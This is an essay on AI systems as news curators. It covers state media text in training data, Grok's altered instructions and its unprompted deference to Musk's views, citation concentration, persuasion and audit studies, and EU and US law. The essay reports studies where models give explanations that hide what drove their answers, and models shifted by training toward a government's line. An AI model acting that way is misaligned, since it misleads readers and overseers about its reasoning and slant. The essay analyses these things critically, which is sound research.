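A government can fill the web with text for models to learn from, and so influence models it neither owns nor regulates. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested this in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for long word sequences that also appeared in about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a company that blocked those sites would still collect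 most of the copies.

Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, which suggests that their training data included those phrases.

The third study is the only one that changed a model's training. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on ordinary Chinese web text. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did. The other two sets of text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while the model with the most training on scripted news answered that China is a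 democracy.

The remaining studies compared languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question about China, one prompted in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%. Several commercial models showed a similar pattern on questions that real users had asked. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government in the local language.

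Chinese speakers may write more favourably about China than English speakers do, which would explain part of the language gap without any state involvement. This is less convincing as an explanation for the whole gap, because scripted news had a stronger effect in the training experiment than other news on the same topics. But the experiment used a small, old model trained on little Chinese text, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. Waight and colleagues concede that no single study is conclusive. They repeated three of the studies on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

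These studies measured models' answers, not which stories a model would select. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) comes closer to measuring selection by counting the outlets that AI systems cite. When people asked questions in their own country's language, the systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. Russia and China account for most of this difference. Prompts in Russian produced 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as prompts in English did. In a comparison that weighted ten countries equally, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

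### Changes to Grok's instructions

People know more about changes to Grok's instructions than about changes to most other chatbots' instructions because its maker, Elon Musk's xAI, has published many of them.

In February 2025, X users noticed an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the company, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved, according to Fortune (2025).

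On 14 May 2025, somebody changed the instructions again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports the company's claim that whoever made the change had got around its review process. If both of xAI's accounts are true, a single employee with access, and not just the owner, could change what Grok told everyone.

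xAI changed Grok's instructions in July after Musk publicly complained that it was "parroting legacy media". By 6 July, xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Fortune (2025) reported on 8 July that xAI had also told it to assume some media information was biased. Grok then praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect. On 11 July, the company told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly. On 15 July, it restored an earlier version of the instructions that allowed politically incorrect answers.

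The New York Times measured the effect by giving Grok 41 questions from a political survey, using its instructions from different dates. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. A few sentences of instructions can therefore change a model's politics in days, but not precisely, since about a third of the answers moved in the opposite direction from the one Musk wanted.

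Grok also deferred to Musk, apparently without being told to. xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that it was an xAI product and searched for what Musk or the company had said. To stop this, xAI added an instruction telling Grok to rely on its own independent analysis (Willison, 2025). A newspaper's staff can also guess what their owner wants, but a model that defers to its owner will do so for every reader.

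Later changes are harder to interpret. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July. The newer model was more likely to answer conservatives and took different positions. The paper concludes that outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended these changes or whether they were a side effect of other training. Nobody can repeat the comparison, because Grok 3 is no longer available.

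Public instructions may also be incomplete. Parikh's team found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of its requests to Grok. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that users of most chatbots can't see when a company changes the system prompt. They may therefore mistake an instruction for the model's own character.

### Grok and the X feed

X's use of Grok to rank posts is a different kind of control. Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the code behind the feed, and X published it on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026). X describes the system as a Grok-based model that predicts how likely a user is to engage with each post, so X still ranks posts by expected engagement. Grok's design improves the predictions, but nobody has instructed the model to judge what matters.

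Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, thinks X's new code reveals less than the old. Earlier versions contained a visible preference for Musk's own posts, he writes in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. In the new version, any preference would be inside the trained model, where reading the code wouldn't reveal it. X's January release also seemed to leave out the training data and the weights. Wiedemann adds that training on engagement favours right-wing populists because anger gets reactions, but he gives no measurements for the new system.

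X seems to have published some weights since then. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with Claude's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like adds 0.708 points to a post's score and a "not interested" click subtracts 55.72, up from 43.2 in August. His reading is unverified. If it is right, a 1% chance of a "not interested" click lowers a post's score by about 0.56 points, as much as a 79% chance of a like raises it. Raising that penalty by 29% in a few months could hide a lot of unwelcome news without anyone at X having to look at a single story.

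### When everyone shares one editor

Suppose five newsrooms work independently and each has a 20% chance of missing an important story. The chance that they all miss it is:

$0.2^5 = 0.00032$

Suppose five newsrooms each miss 20% of important stories, independently of one another. Out of 10,000 such stories, all five would miss about three. If they all relied on one curator that also missed 20%, all five would miss the same 2,000. Each newsroom would miss about 2,000 stories either way, so an editor who compared the tool only with their own staff would see no problem.

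Real newsrooms aren't independent. They read the same agencies and watch one another, and many cities have only one newsroom that might cover a council vote. Suppose that for a share *c* of stories, all five follow the same lead and so miss or catch the story together. Then:

$P(\text{all miss}) = 0.2c + 0.00032(1-c)$

If *c* is 0.3, a shared curator would need a miss rate of about 6% or lower to leave the public no worse off, which is demanding but not absurd. Copying among newsrooms can also help, because when one finds a story, the others can follow it up.

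Using five different AI curators wouldn't restore the first figure, since the audits found that models tend to favour the same sources. Carragher measured how closely the systems agreed on which outlets to cite most. The median correlation between pairs of systems was 0.65, compared with about 0.26 if they had shared only a tendency to cite popular sites.

A shared curator would also be easier to manipulate, because a press office would need to find only one trick that works on it instead of persuading editors at several newsrooms. Publishers already adjust their pages so that AI systems cite them more often, a practice called generative engine optimisation.

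### Which outlets AI systems cite

Carragher's study, from October 2026, covers 9,761 news sites in 77 countries and seven AI systems. It uses the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers. If $s_i$ is the percentage of news traffic that goes to owner *i*:

$\text{HHI} = \sum_i s_i^2$

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equally sized owners. Four owners with 25% each have an index of 2,500, which works out at four. Carragher calculated the same index for citations and divided it by the index for traffic, so a figure above 1 means that an AI system spreads its citations less widely than people spread their visits. These are the medians for the five systems with the best data:

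| System | By outlet | By owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Grok ranks best, even though its owner has publicly interfered with it. One man can still control a curator that cites many outlets.

Carragher compares the effect with that of Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner. Combining the two companies' sites raises his American index by 9.9%. If all traffic from ordinary search passed through Google AI Overviews and followed its citations, the index would rise by 33.3%. In the median country, it would rise by about 26%, roughly the same as going from 5.8 equally sized owners to 4.6.

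That scenario is deliberately extreme, and Carragher says that only data collected over time could show whether traffic will follow citations. AI systems also cite few sources by design, so some of the concentration may be unavoidable. The main set of queries was in English and weighted towards the United States, and only 1,653 of the 4,584 cited sites had a known owner. The finding that citations are more concentrated than traffic looks fairly solid because it appears in all five systems, but the comparison with the merger is much weaker.

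### From selection to opinion

The evidence that AI systems can change people's political opinions comes mainly from experiments in which the systems were trying to persuade. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting models to offer more information, and the more persuasive models were also less accurate.

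Another study, published in Nature, assigned more than 2,000 people to chatbots that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025).

These effects don't carry over directly to a curator. In the experiments, a model argued with someone who was paying attention and could answer back. A curator only chooses what people read, so one day's selection probably has a much smaller effect. But the curator would make a new selection every day, and readers would find its influence harder to recognise as persuasion. Although neither experiment tested this, an average shift of a few tenths of a point, impossible to notice in one reader, could matter in a close election if most voters used the same curator.

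The results suggest that later training and instructions, which an owner can change quietly, affect persuasiveness more than model size. With the right training, small, widely available models can become as persuasive as the largest ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). So the power to persuade won't necessarily belong only to the biggest companies.

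### Paying for the reporting

A machine curator depends on people to report the news, but it may take away the visits to news sites that pay for their reporting. Carragher cites a recent estimate that people click about one in twenty AI citation links, well below the rate for ordinary search results.

Suppose 20,000 people look up the pool vote and see a link to the local paper's report, which cost $150 of a reporter's time. If a fifth of them would click an ordinary search result, and the paper earns five cents a visit, it makes $200, which covers the cost. If only one in twenty clicks a link under an AI answer, it makes $50, which doesn't. (The one-in-twenty figure is real, and the others are invented.) The AI system has used the report either way, but the paper has less reason to send a reporter to the next meeting.

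News is expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so Carragher expects falling revenue to favour large groups that can spread the cost of a story over many sites. He also mentions continuing layoffs, and publishers' lawsuits against AI companies over lost traffic and advertising. But newspapers were cutting jobs long before chatbots existed, and his data don't show how many of the recent layoffs are due to AI. Lost clicks will do less harm to a paper funded by subscriptions, at least until its subscribers decide that AI summaries are enough.

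State media don't have this problem, because governments pay for them. Waight and colleagues note that state outlets often leave their articles free to read, while publishers of high-quality work are restricting access to theirs. If AI answers weaken commercial newspapers further, governments could supply a larger share of the free text that future models learn from.

AI companies could replace the lost income with licence fees. This would keep some reporters employed, but it would also give the companies a say in which newsrooms survive. A national agency with a large archive can negotiate with OpenAI, but a weekly paper whose main asset is a reporter who covers council meetings has much less to bargain with. That reporter would also have good reason to be careful when writing about a company that pays the paper a licence fee.

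### Would competing curators spread power?

The best reply to these concerns is that a few owners already control much of the news. Carragher found that in the 42 countries with the best data, the largest owner typically has 29% of news traffic and the largest four together have 72%. Journalists also report more pressure from owners in countries where the largest owner has a bigger share (a correlation of 0.36). The objection that one rich man might control a machine editor also applies to many newspapers.

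Competition might work better among AI systems than among newspapers, because a reader can open a second chatbot in seconds, while a town can't easily start a second paper. Carragher notes that people who consult several systems see more outlets than people who consult one. The systems can also differ a great deal, as in Parikh's races, where Grok and GPT chose the same candidate less than 10% of the time.

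That kind of difference is only partly useful. Comparing two curators with opposite politics will probably expose the slant of each, as it does with two partisan newspapers, but it won't necessarily reveal the stories they miss. Grok and GPT could give different assessments of every council candidate, yet both miss the council's vote to close the pool because neither has access to the minutes.

Competition also depends on people switching, and most people stay with whatever comes with their phone or search engine. Giving readers control over a single large feed helps a little. Facebook now lets users describe in their own words what they want to see, but Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that the company combines those descriptions with everything it has already inferred from their behaviour. Meta still decides how much the descriptions count.

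Small models can be good enough for some purposes, so a library or a group of local papers could probably afford to run its own curator with instructions that anyone could read. Such curators would do more to spread power than a choice between two giant companies. Readers would need to know that the curator existed, and it would need reporting to select from. It would also be influenced by its model's training data, which might include several million documents that the Chinese state helped to write.

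## Whether the public could notice and correct a machine editor's errors

Even a library's AI curator with public instructions would make mistakes, and somebody would have to notice them. If readers could catch most of these mistakes, handing some editorial decisions to AI would be much less risky.

### Being trusted and deserving it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that more trust is a poor aim in itself, because people can also trust liars. What matters is whether they trust the reliable and distrust the unreliable. For a news curator, one rough measure is:

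$\text{discrimination} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{sound}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{faulty})$

A reader who accepts 90% of sound answers and 30% of faulty ones scores 0.6, the difference between the two rates. A reader who accepts every answer, or none, scores 0. Surveys mostly measure how much people trust AI, which is weak evidence of how they would score.

In its nine-country survey, the Reuters Institute asked how comfortable people were with news made in different ways. ECO reports the shares who felt very or somewhat comfortable:

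| How the news is made | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 19% |
| Mostly by a journalist, with some help from AI | 45% |
| Entirely by a journalist | 67% |

Human oversight raises comfort with AI-made news by only seven points. People may doubt that the oversight happens, since only about a third of respondents in the previous year's survey thought journalists regularly check AI output before publishing it (NewscastStudio, *Public use of generative AI grows*, 2025). Young adults are more open to news made entirely by AI (22% of those aged 18 to 24, against 7% of those over 55), but 68% of each group are comfortable with news made entirely by journalists.

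*El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (Santamato, 2026) reports that, in the six countries with earlier data, the share of people expecting AI to make news less trustworthy exceeded the share expecting the opposite by 17 points. The gap for transparency was 10 points.

Yet 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers they get, because those who distrust chatbots mostly avoid them. The American pollster Pew Research Center found in *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026) that 76% of adults who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as at least a minor reason for not using them. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. Felix Simon thinks convenience explains the move to AI better than trust does, according to Son Dakika's *Reuters Enstitüsü raporunda Türkiye'de habere güven yüzde 28'e geriledi* (2026).

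Some people don't know whether they are relying on AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that 13% used chatbots for news and 60% read AI summaries in search results, while another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one.

*Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,153 US adults in August 2025. Among those who got news from chatbots, only 24% found it easy to tell what was true, and about half at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate. The survey doesn't show whether they were right or how many errors they missed.

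Unlike these questions, one in the Reuters Institute's 2023 Digital News Report was about who should choose the stories. 30% of people thought that automatic selection based on what they had read before was a good way to get news, and even fewer, 27%, said the same of selection by editors and journalists. The question concerned personalised feeds rather than language models, but the result suggests that the public's strong preference for human writers doesn't extend to human editors.

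### Whether a machine label makes news seem fairer

A reader who thinks machines have no politics might be less alert to a machine's slant. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman found some evidence of this in a 2021 experiment. When they attributed a story to an AI journalist, readers were more inclined to think its author was objective, and those who did saw less bias against their own side.

Labels can also make people more suspicious. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this with a sample designed to represent the UK's adult population. Half the participants saw a text labeled as AI-generated, and the other half saw the same text without the label. The label made people think the text was less accurate but had limited other effects. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results, perhaps because many relied on volunteers who had signed up for online surveys.

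These results are compatible, since a reader can think a machine is impartial and still expect it to get facts wrong. People may also judge a machine more favorably when it checks news than when it writes news. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that labels slant in news coverage. Members of the public trusted its labels. Their trust didn't fall when they learned that AI produced the labels, and it rose when they learned that people were also involved. The experts in the study were less trusting.

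Changing the wording of a story may matter more than labelling it. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had language models rewrite partisan news, and people on the other political side became more receptive to it. When the models simulated conservative and liberal readers, they overestimated this effect. A company that tests its curator on simulated readers could therefore get results that are too favourable. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) also found that AI browsers' summaries reduced political bias and negative emotion.

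Those are real benefits, but loaded language is also one of the few warnings a reader gets. "Council saves money by robbing children of their pool" makes readers wonder what the writer left out. They might suspect nothing if a calm paragraph about the same vote left out that a councillor owns the land next door.

### Following advice from a known machine

People can follow a machine's advice even when they know where it came from. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, published in Scientific Reports in April 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed 767 Americans one of these answers and then asked them about a runaway trolley that would kill five people unless somebody sacrificed one.

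The advice moved people's judgements in whichever direction it pointed, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said it had not influenced them.

That chatbot is long obsolete, and few people have a settled opinion about trolleys. A newer experiment used news. *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) showed people headlines with verdicts from ChatGPT, which ranged from "accurate" to "inaccurate", and asked how accurate the headlines were. The paper reports the results as *F* statistics, which are easier to compare after converting them into shares of the variation in people's ratings:

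$\eta_p^2 = \dfrac{F \times df_1}{F \times df_1 + df_2}$

ChatGPT's verdict accounts for about a third of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained (*F*(3, 5062) = 831.62, partial η² = 0.33). The paper also finds that people's politics affected how they responded to the verdicts, but the partial η² for that effect is below 0.01, so partisans evidently didn't ignore ChatGPT when it contradicted them.

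Following a verdict is sensible if the verdict is usually right, so a large effect isn't proof of over-reliance. Shaw and Nave's experiments provide stronger evidence, because people in them adopted answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

AI assistance may also be least useful to the people who need it most. *Rating Reliability and Bias in News Articles* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2019), an older study of 654 people, found that AI assistance with explanations made people better at judging how reliable and biased articles were. But those who often read and shared news on social media were worse at spotting problems than those who didn't, while regular news readers did much better.

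### Why nobody complains about a missing story

A false statement gives readers something to look up, but they can notice a missing story only if they already know about the event.

A newspaper's errors are somewhat easier to notice and correct because every reader receives the same edition. Suppose a local paper has 20,000 readers, 50 of whom already know about a vote to close the pool. If the paper leaves the vote out, all 50 can see that it is missing. Some will ring the editor, and their calls help the other 19,950 readers too.

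Suppose a personalised curator serves the same people. Its data show that the 50 are keen swimmers, so it shows the story to 48 of them and leaves it out for nearly everyone else. Only two of the people who miss the story know enough to complain, and each may assume the problem is with their own settings. Personalisation is most likely to hide a story from people who don't know about it, so the omission is hard to discover even when the curator works as intended.

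A chatbot's errors also leave little lasting evidence. A historian can look up what a newspaper printed on any day in 1964, and the volunteers who monitored WLBT in Mississippi could all watch the same broadcast. Two people who ask a chatbot what the council decided may get different answers, and the same person may get another one an hour later. Somebody who complains about an answer may have only a screenshot as evidence.

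Staff can sometimes notice errors that readers miss. In December 2025, Washington Post journalists complained about errors in the paper's AI-generated podcasts, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* (2026). The Post kept the project going and described it as still in development. An outlet with no reporters would have had nobody on staff to raise these complaints.

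### Logs and outside audits

The most direct remedy for omission is a log of everything the curator rejected. A useful log would record the candidate stories, their scores, the instruction given to the model and the model's version. The operator would also have to keep old versions available so that people could rerun disputed decisions. A newsroom that receives 2,000 stories a day could manage this easily.

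A large platform would find it harder to publish a log of its decisions. If it chooses from 1,000 candidate stories for each of 10 million users a day, it makes ten billion decisions daily, and publishing them would reveal what its users read. As a compromise, it could publish a daily reference edition showing what the system selects in each city for a user with no reading history. Anyone could inspect and archive that edition, though it wouldn't match what real users saw. Neither a log nor a reference edition could reveal a story that never entered the candidate pool.

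Outsiders can also audit a curator without the operator's help. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (2019) did this for Apple News by collecting screenshots from volunteers and running simulated users. The researchers found little personalisation in the app's algorithmic Trending Stories section, so they could compare it over two months with Top Stories, which editors chose. The editors used a wider range of outlets, spread their choices more evenly among them, and picked more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm picked more celebrity news.

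That is a useful comparison of human and machine curation, although the algorithm is old and had nothing like a language model's ability to follow instructions. The method also worked well partly because most users saw the same thing. With a personalised curator, auditors need many test accounts. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of two groups that see a story, then to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference they need roughly this many accounts in each group:

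$n = \dfrac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$

If 30% of accounts in rich districts saw the pool story but only 20% of those in poor districts did, the auditors would need about 290 accounts in each group to detect the difference. They would also have to choose the story in advance, so they would already need to suspect that some accounts weren't being shown it. Routine audits are better at finding patterns across thousands of stories than at detecting that a particular story is missing.

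### Published rules and stated reasons

If selection rules were published, readers could object to them, but a model may apply a rule in ways readers can't predict from its wording. Models told to pick "informative and educational" posts chose noticeably fewer by right-leaning authors, which nobody could have known from the instruction.

The operator could also have the model explain each choice. An explanation helps people correct a mistake only if it describes what drove the choice, and there is good evidence that explanations sometimes don't. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written explanations gave other reasons for the choice and almost never mentioned the pattern.

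Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. Researchers added hints to the questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now out of date, and newer ones may disclose more of what influenced their answers, but a newsroom shouldn't assume that they do.

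Swapping outlet names, as in the AllSides test, would check whether a model's stated reason for choosing a news report is the real one. If the model picks CNN's report on the pool for its "more detailed sourcing", then picks the other report for the same reason after the swap, the sourcing can't be what decided its choice.

### Corrections and appeals

When a newspaper prints a correction, many of those who read the mistake never see it. A chatbot company could do better, because it has a record of who asked what. If its chatbot gave the wrong count for a vote, for example, the company could find every user who was told that count and send them the right one.

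The difficulty is finding all the faulty answers. A wrong count in an article appears in one sentence, but a model may repeat the same mistake in thousands of different wordings, and fixing one may not prevent the next. Corrections also require a false statement, so if an answer left out the need for a second reading, the company would first have to decide whether that was an error.

Appeals work best for people who know how a decision affected them. A café owner who finds a false report that her business is closing can ask for its removal. A residents' group won't know that the curator ranked its press release 140th out of 200 unless the operator tells everyone who submitted something where they ranked. Operators could do this for press releases at very little cost, but it would also help press offices learn to manipulate the rankings. The operator might therefore reasonably give reasons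 only when somebody appeals, and have a person decide the appeal.

### European law

The EU regulates AI-written text and platforms' feeds under different laws. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated text, exempts an outlet only if the text has undergone review or editorial control and the outlet has editorial responsibility for it. Breaking the rule can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

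Accepting responsibility for AI-generated text is therefore not enough to avoid the labelling requirement in Article 50(4). Emilio Salmeri answers for what Redazione Zero publishes, but nobody there reads the stories before publication, so the site would presumably have to label them unless his written rules count as editorial control. The requirement also covers only text that an AI system has generated or altered, so it wouldn't apply to a front page where software chose every story but people wrote them all.

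Even when the law requires a label, many readers may not notice it. Simon reports that 24% of people across the nine countries had seen a label on news content in the past week.

Selection falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online platforms since February 2024. Article 27 requires platforms to publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that orders what users see. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties once the European Commission designates them. They must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, assess risks to public debate and media pluralism, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data.

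Courts and regulators have begun to enforce some of this. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a feed without profiling that stays on once they choose it, because the apps kept switching people back. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the move to a Grok-based feed.

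Under the Act, a platform that demotes a post for breaking its terms must also normally tell the user why and consider a complaint, and it can't leave the decision on that complaint entirely to software. But most posts that a curator leaves out are ones the system predicted few people would click on. These posts haven't broken any rule, so their authors have no such right.

Chatbots don't fit the Act neatly, since it was written for services that host or search for other people's material. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. An AI-native newsroom that publishes only its own articles would mostly fall outside these duties and be subject to the AI Act and ordinary press law instead.

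### American law

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to tell any editor what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority said that selecting and ordering other people's speech can be protected expression, as it is for a newspaper. But the Court sent both cases back to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws, and it left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

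Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but wrote separately about AI. She imagined a platform whose owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model decide what counts as hateful. In that case, she asked, "has a human being with First Amendment rights made an inherently expressive 'choice'"? She didn't answer. If the answer is no, an owner who hands over more of the decision gets less constitutional protection, and the government can intervene more easily.

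That could allow useful rules, such as a duty to keep logs. It could also let a hostile official order a machine editor to run or drop a story, which the official couldn't do to a newspaper. An operator that writes a detailed selection rule has a better claim to protection than one that asks for whatever is "relevant", because a model following the detailed rule is carrying out a choice people made.

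A lower court considered a related question in May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The judge declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and the parties later agreed to settle. The case concerned companionship rather than news, so it only hints at how courts might treat an AI news curator.

Being protected as a speaker can also expose a company to lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post. In August 2024, a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to rule that this immunity didn't cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. The case involved a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly.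 An AI company would have an even harder time claiming immunity for a paragraph its model wrote, although the Supreme Court hasn't ruled on this.

### Suing over an AI answer

Defamation cases test who is legally responsible for false statements by AI systems. In the first prominent American case, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled against him because ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes, the journalist hadn't believed the claim, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault, and he hadn't suffered any damage.

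Those facts were unusually favourable to the company, so the ruling is little guide to cases where a reader believes a false answer and repeats it. A disclaimer is also hard to reconcile with selling the product as a source of news, since a newspaper couldn't avoid liability by printing "we may be wrong" on every page.

Other claimants have had some success. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over false statements that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser. He sued Google in October over other false claims. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. The court treated xAI as responsible for the statement. By the end of 2025, no American jury had decided a defamation claim over an AI answer.

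Defamation law can make companies more careful about naming people, but it doesn't help a resident who never heard about the pool vote. Nobody can sue a curator for leaving the vote out, because an omission is defamatory only if it makes what remains false and damaging. The risk of lawsuits might even lead a company to leave out more stories about powerful people who can afford lawyers.

People also have to find out what a system shows others about them. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over a false claim in AI Overviews that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it learned of the claim after customers cancelled contracts and explained that they had seen it on Google.
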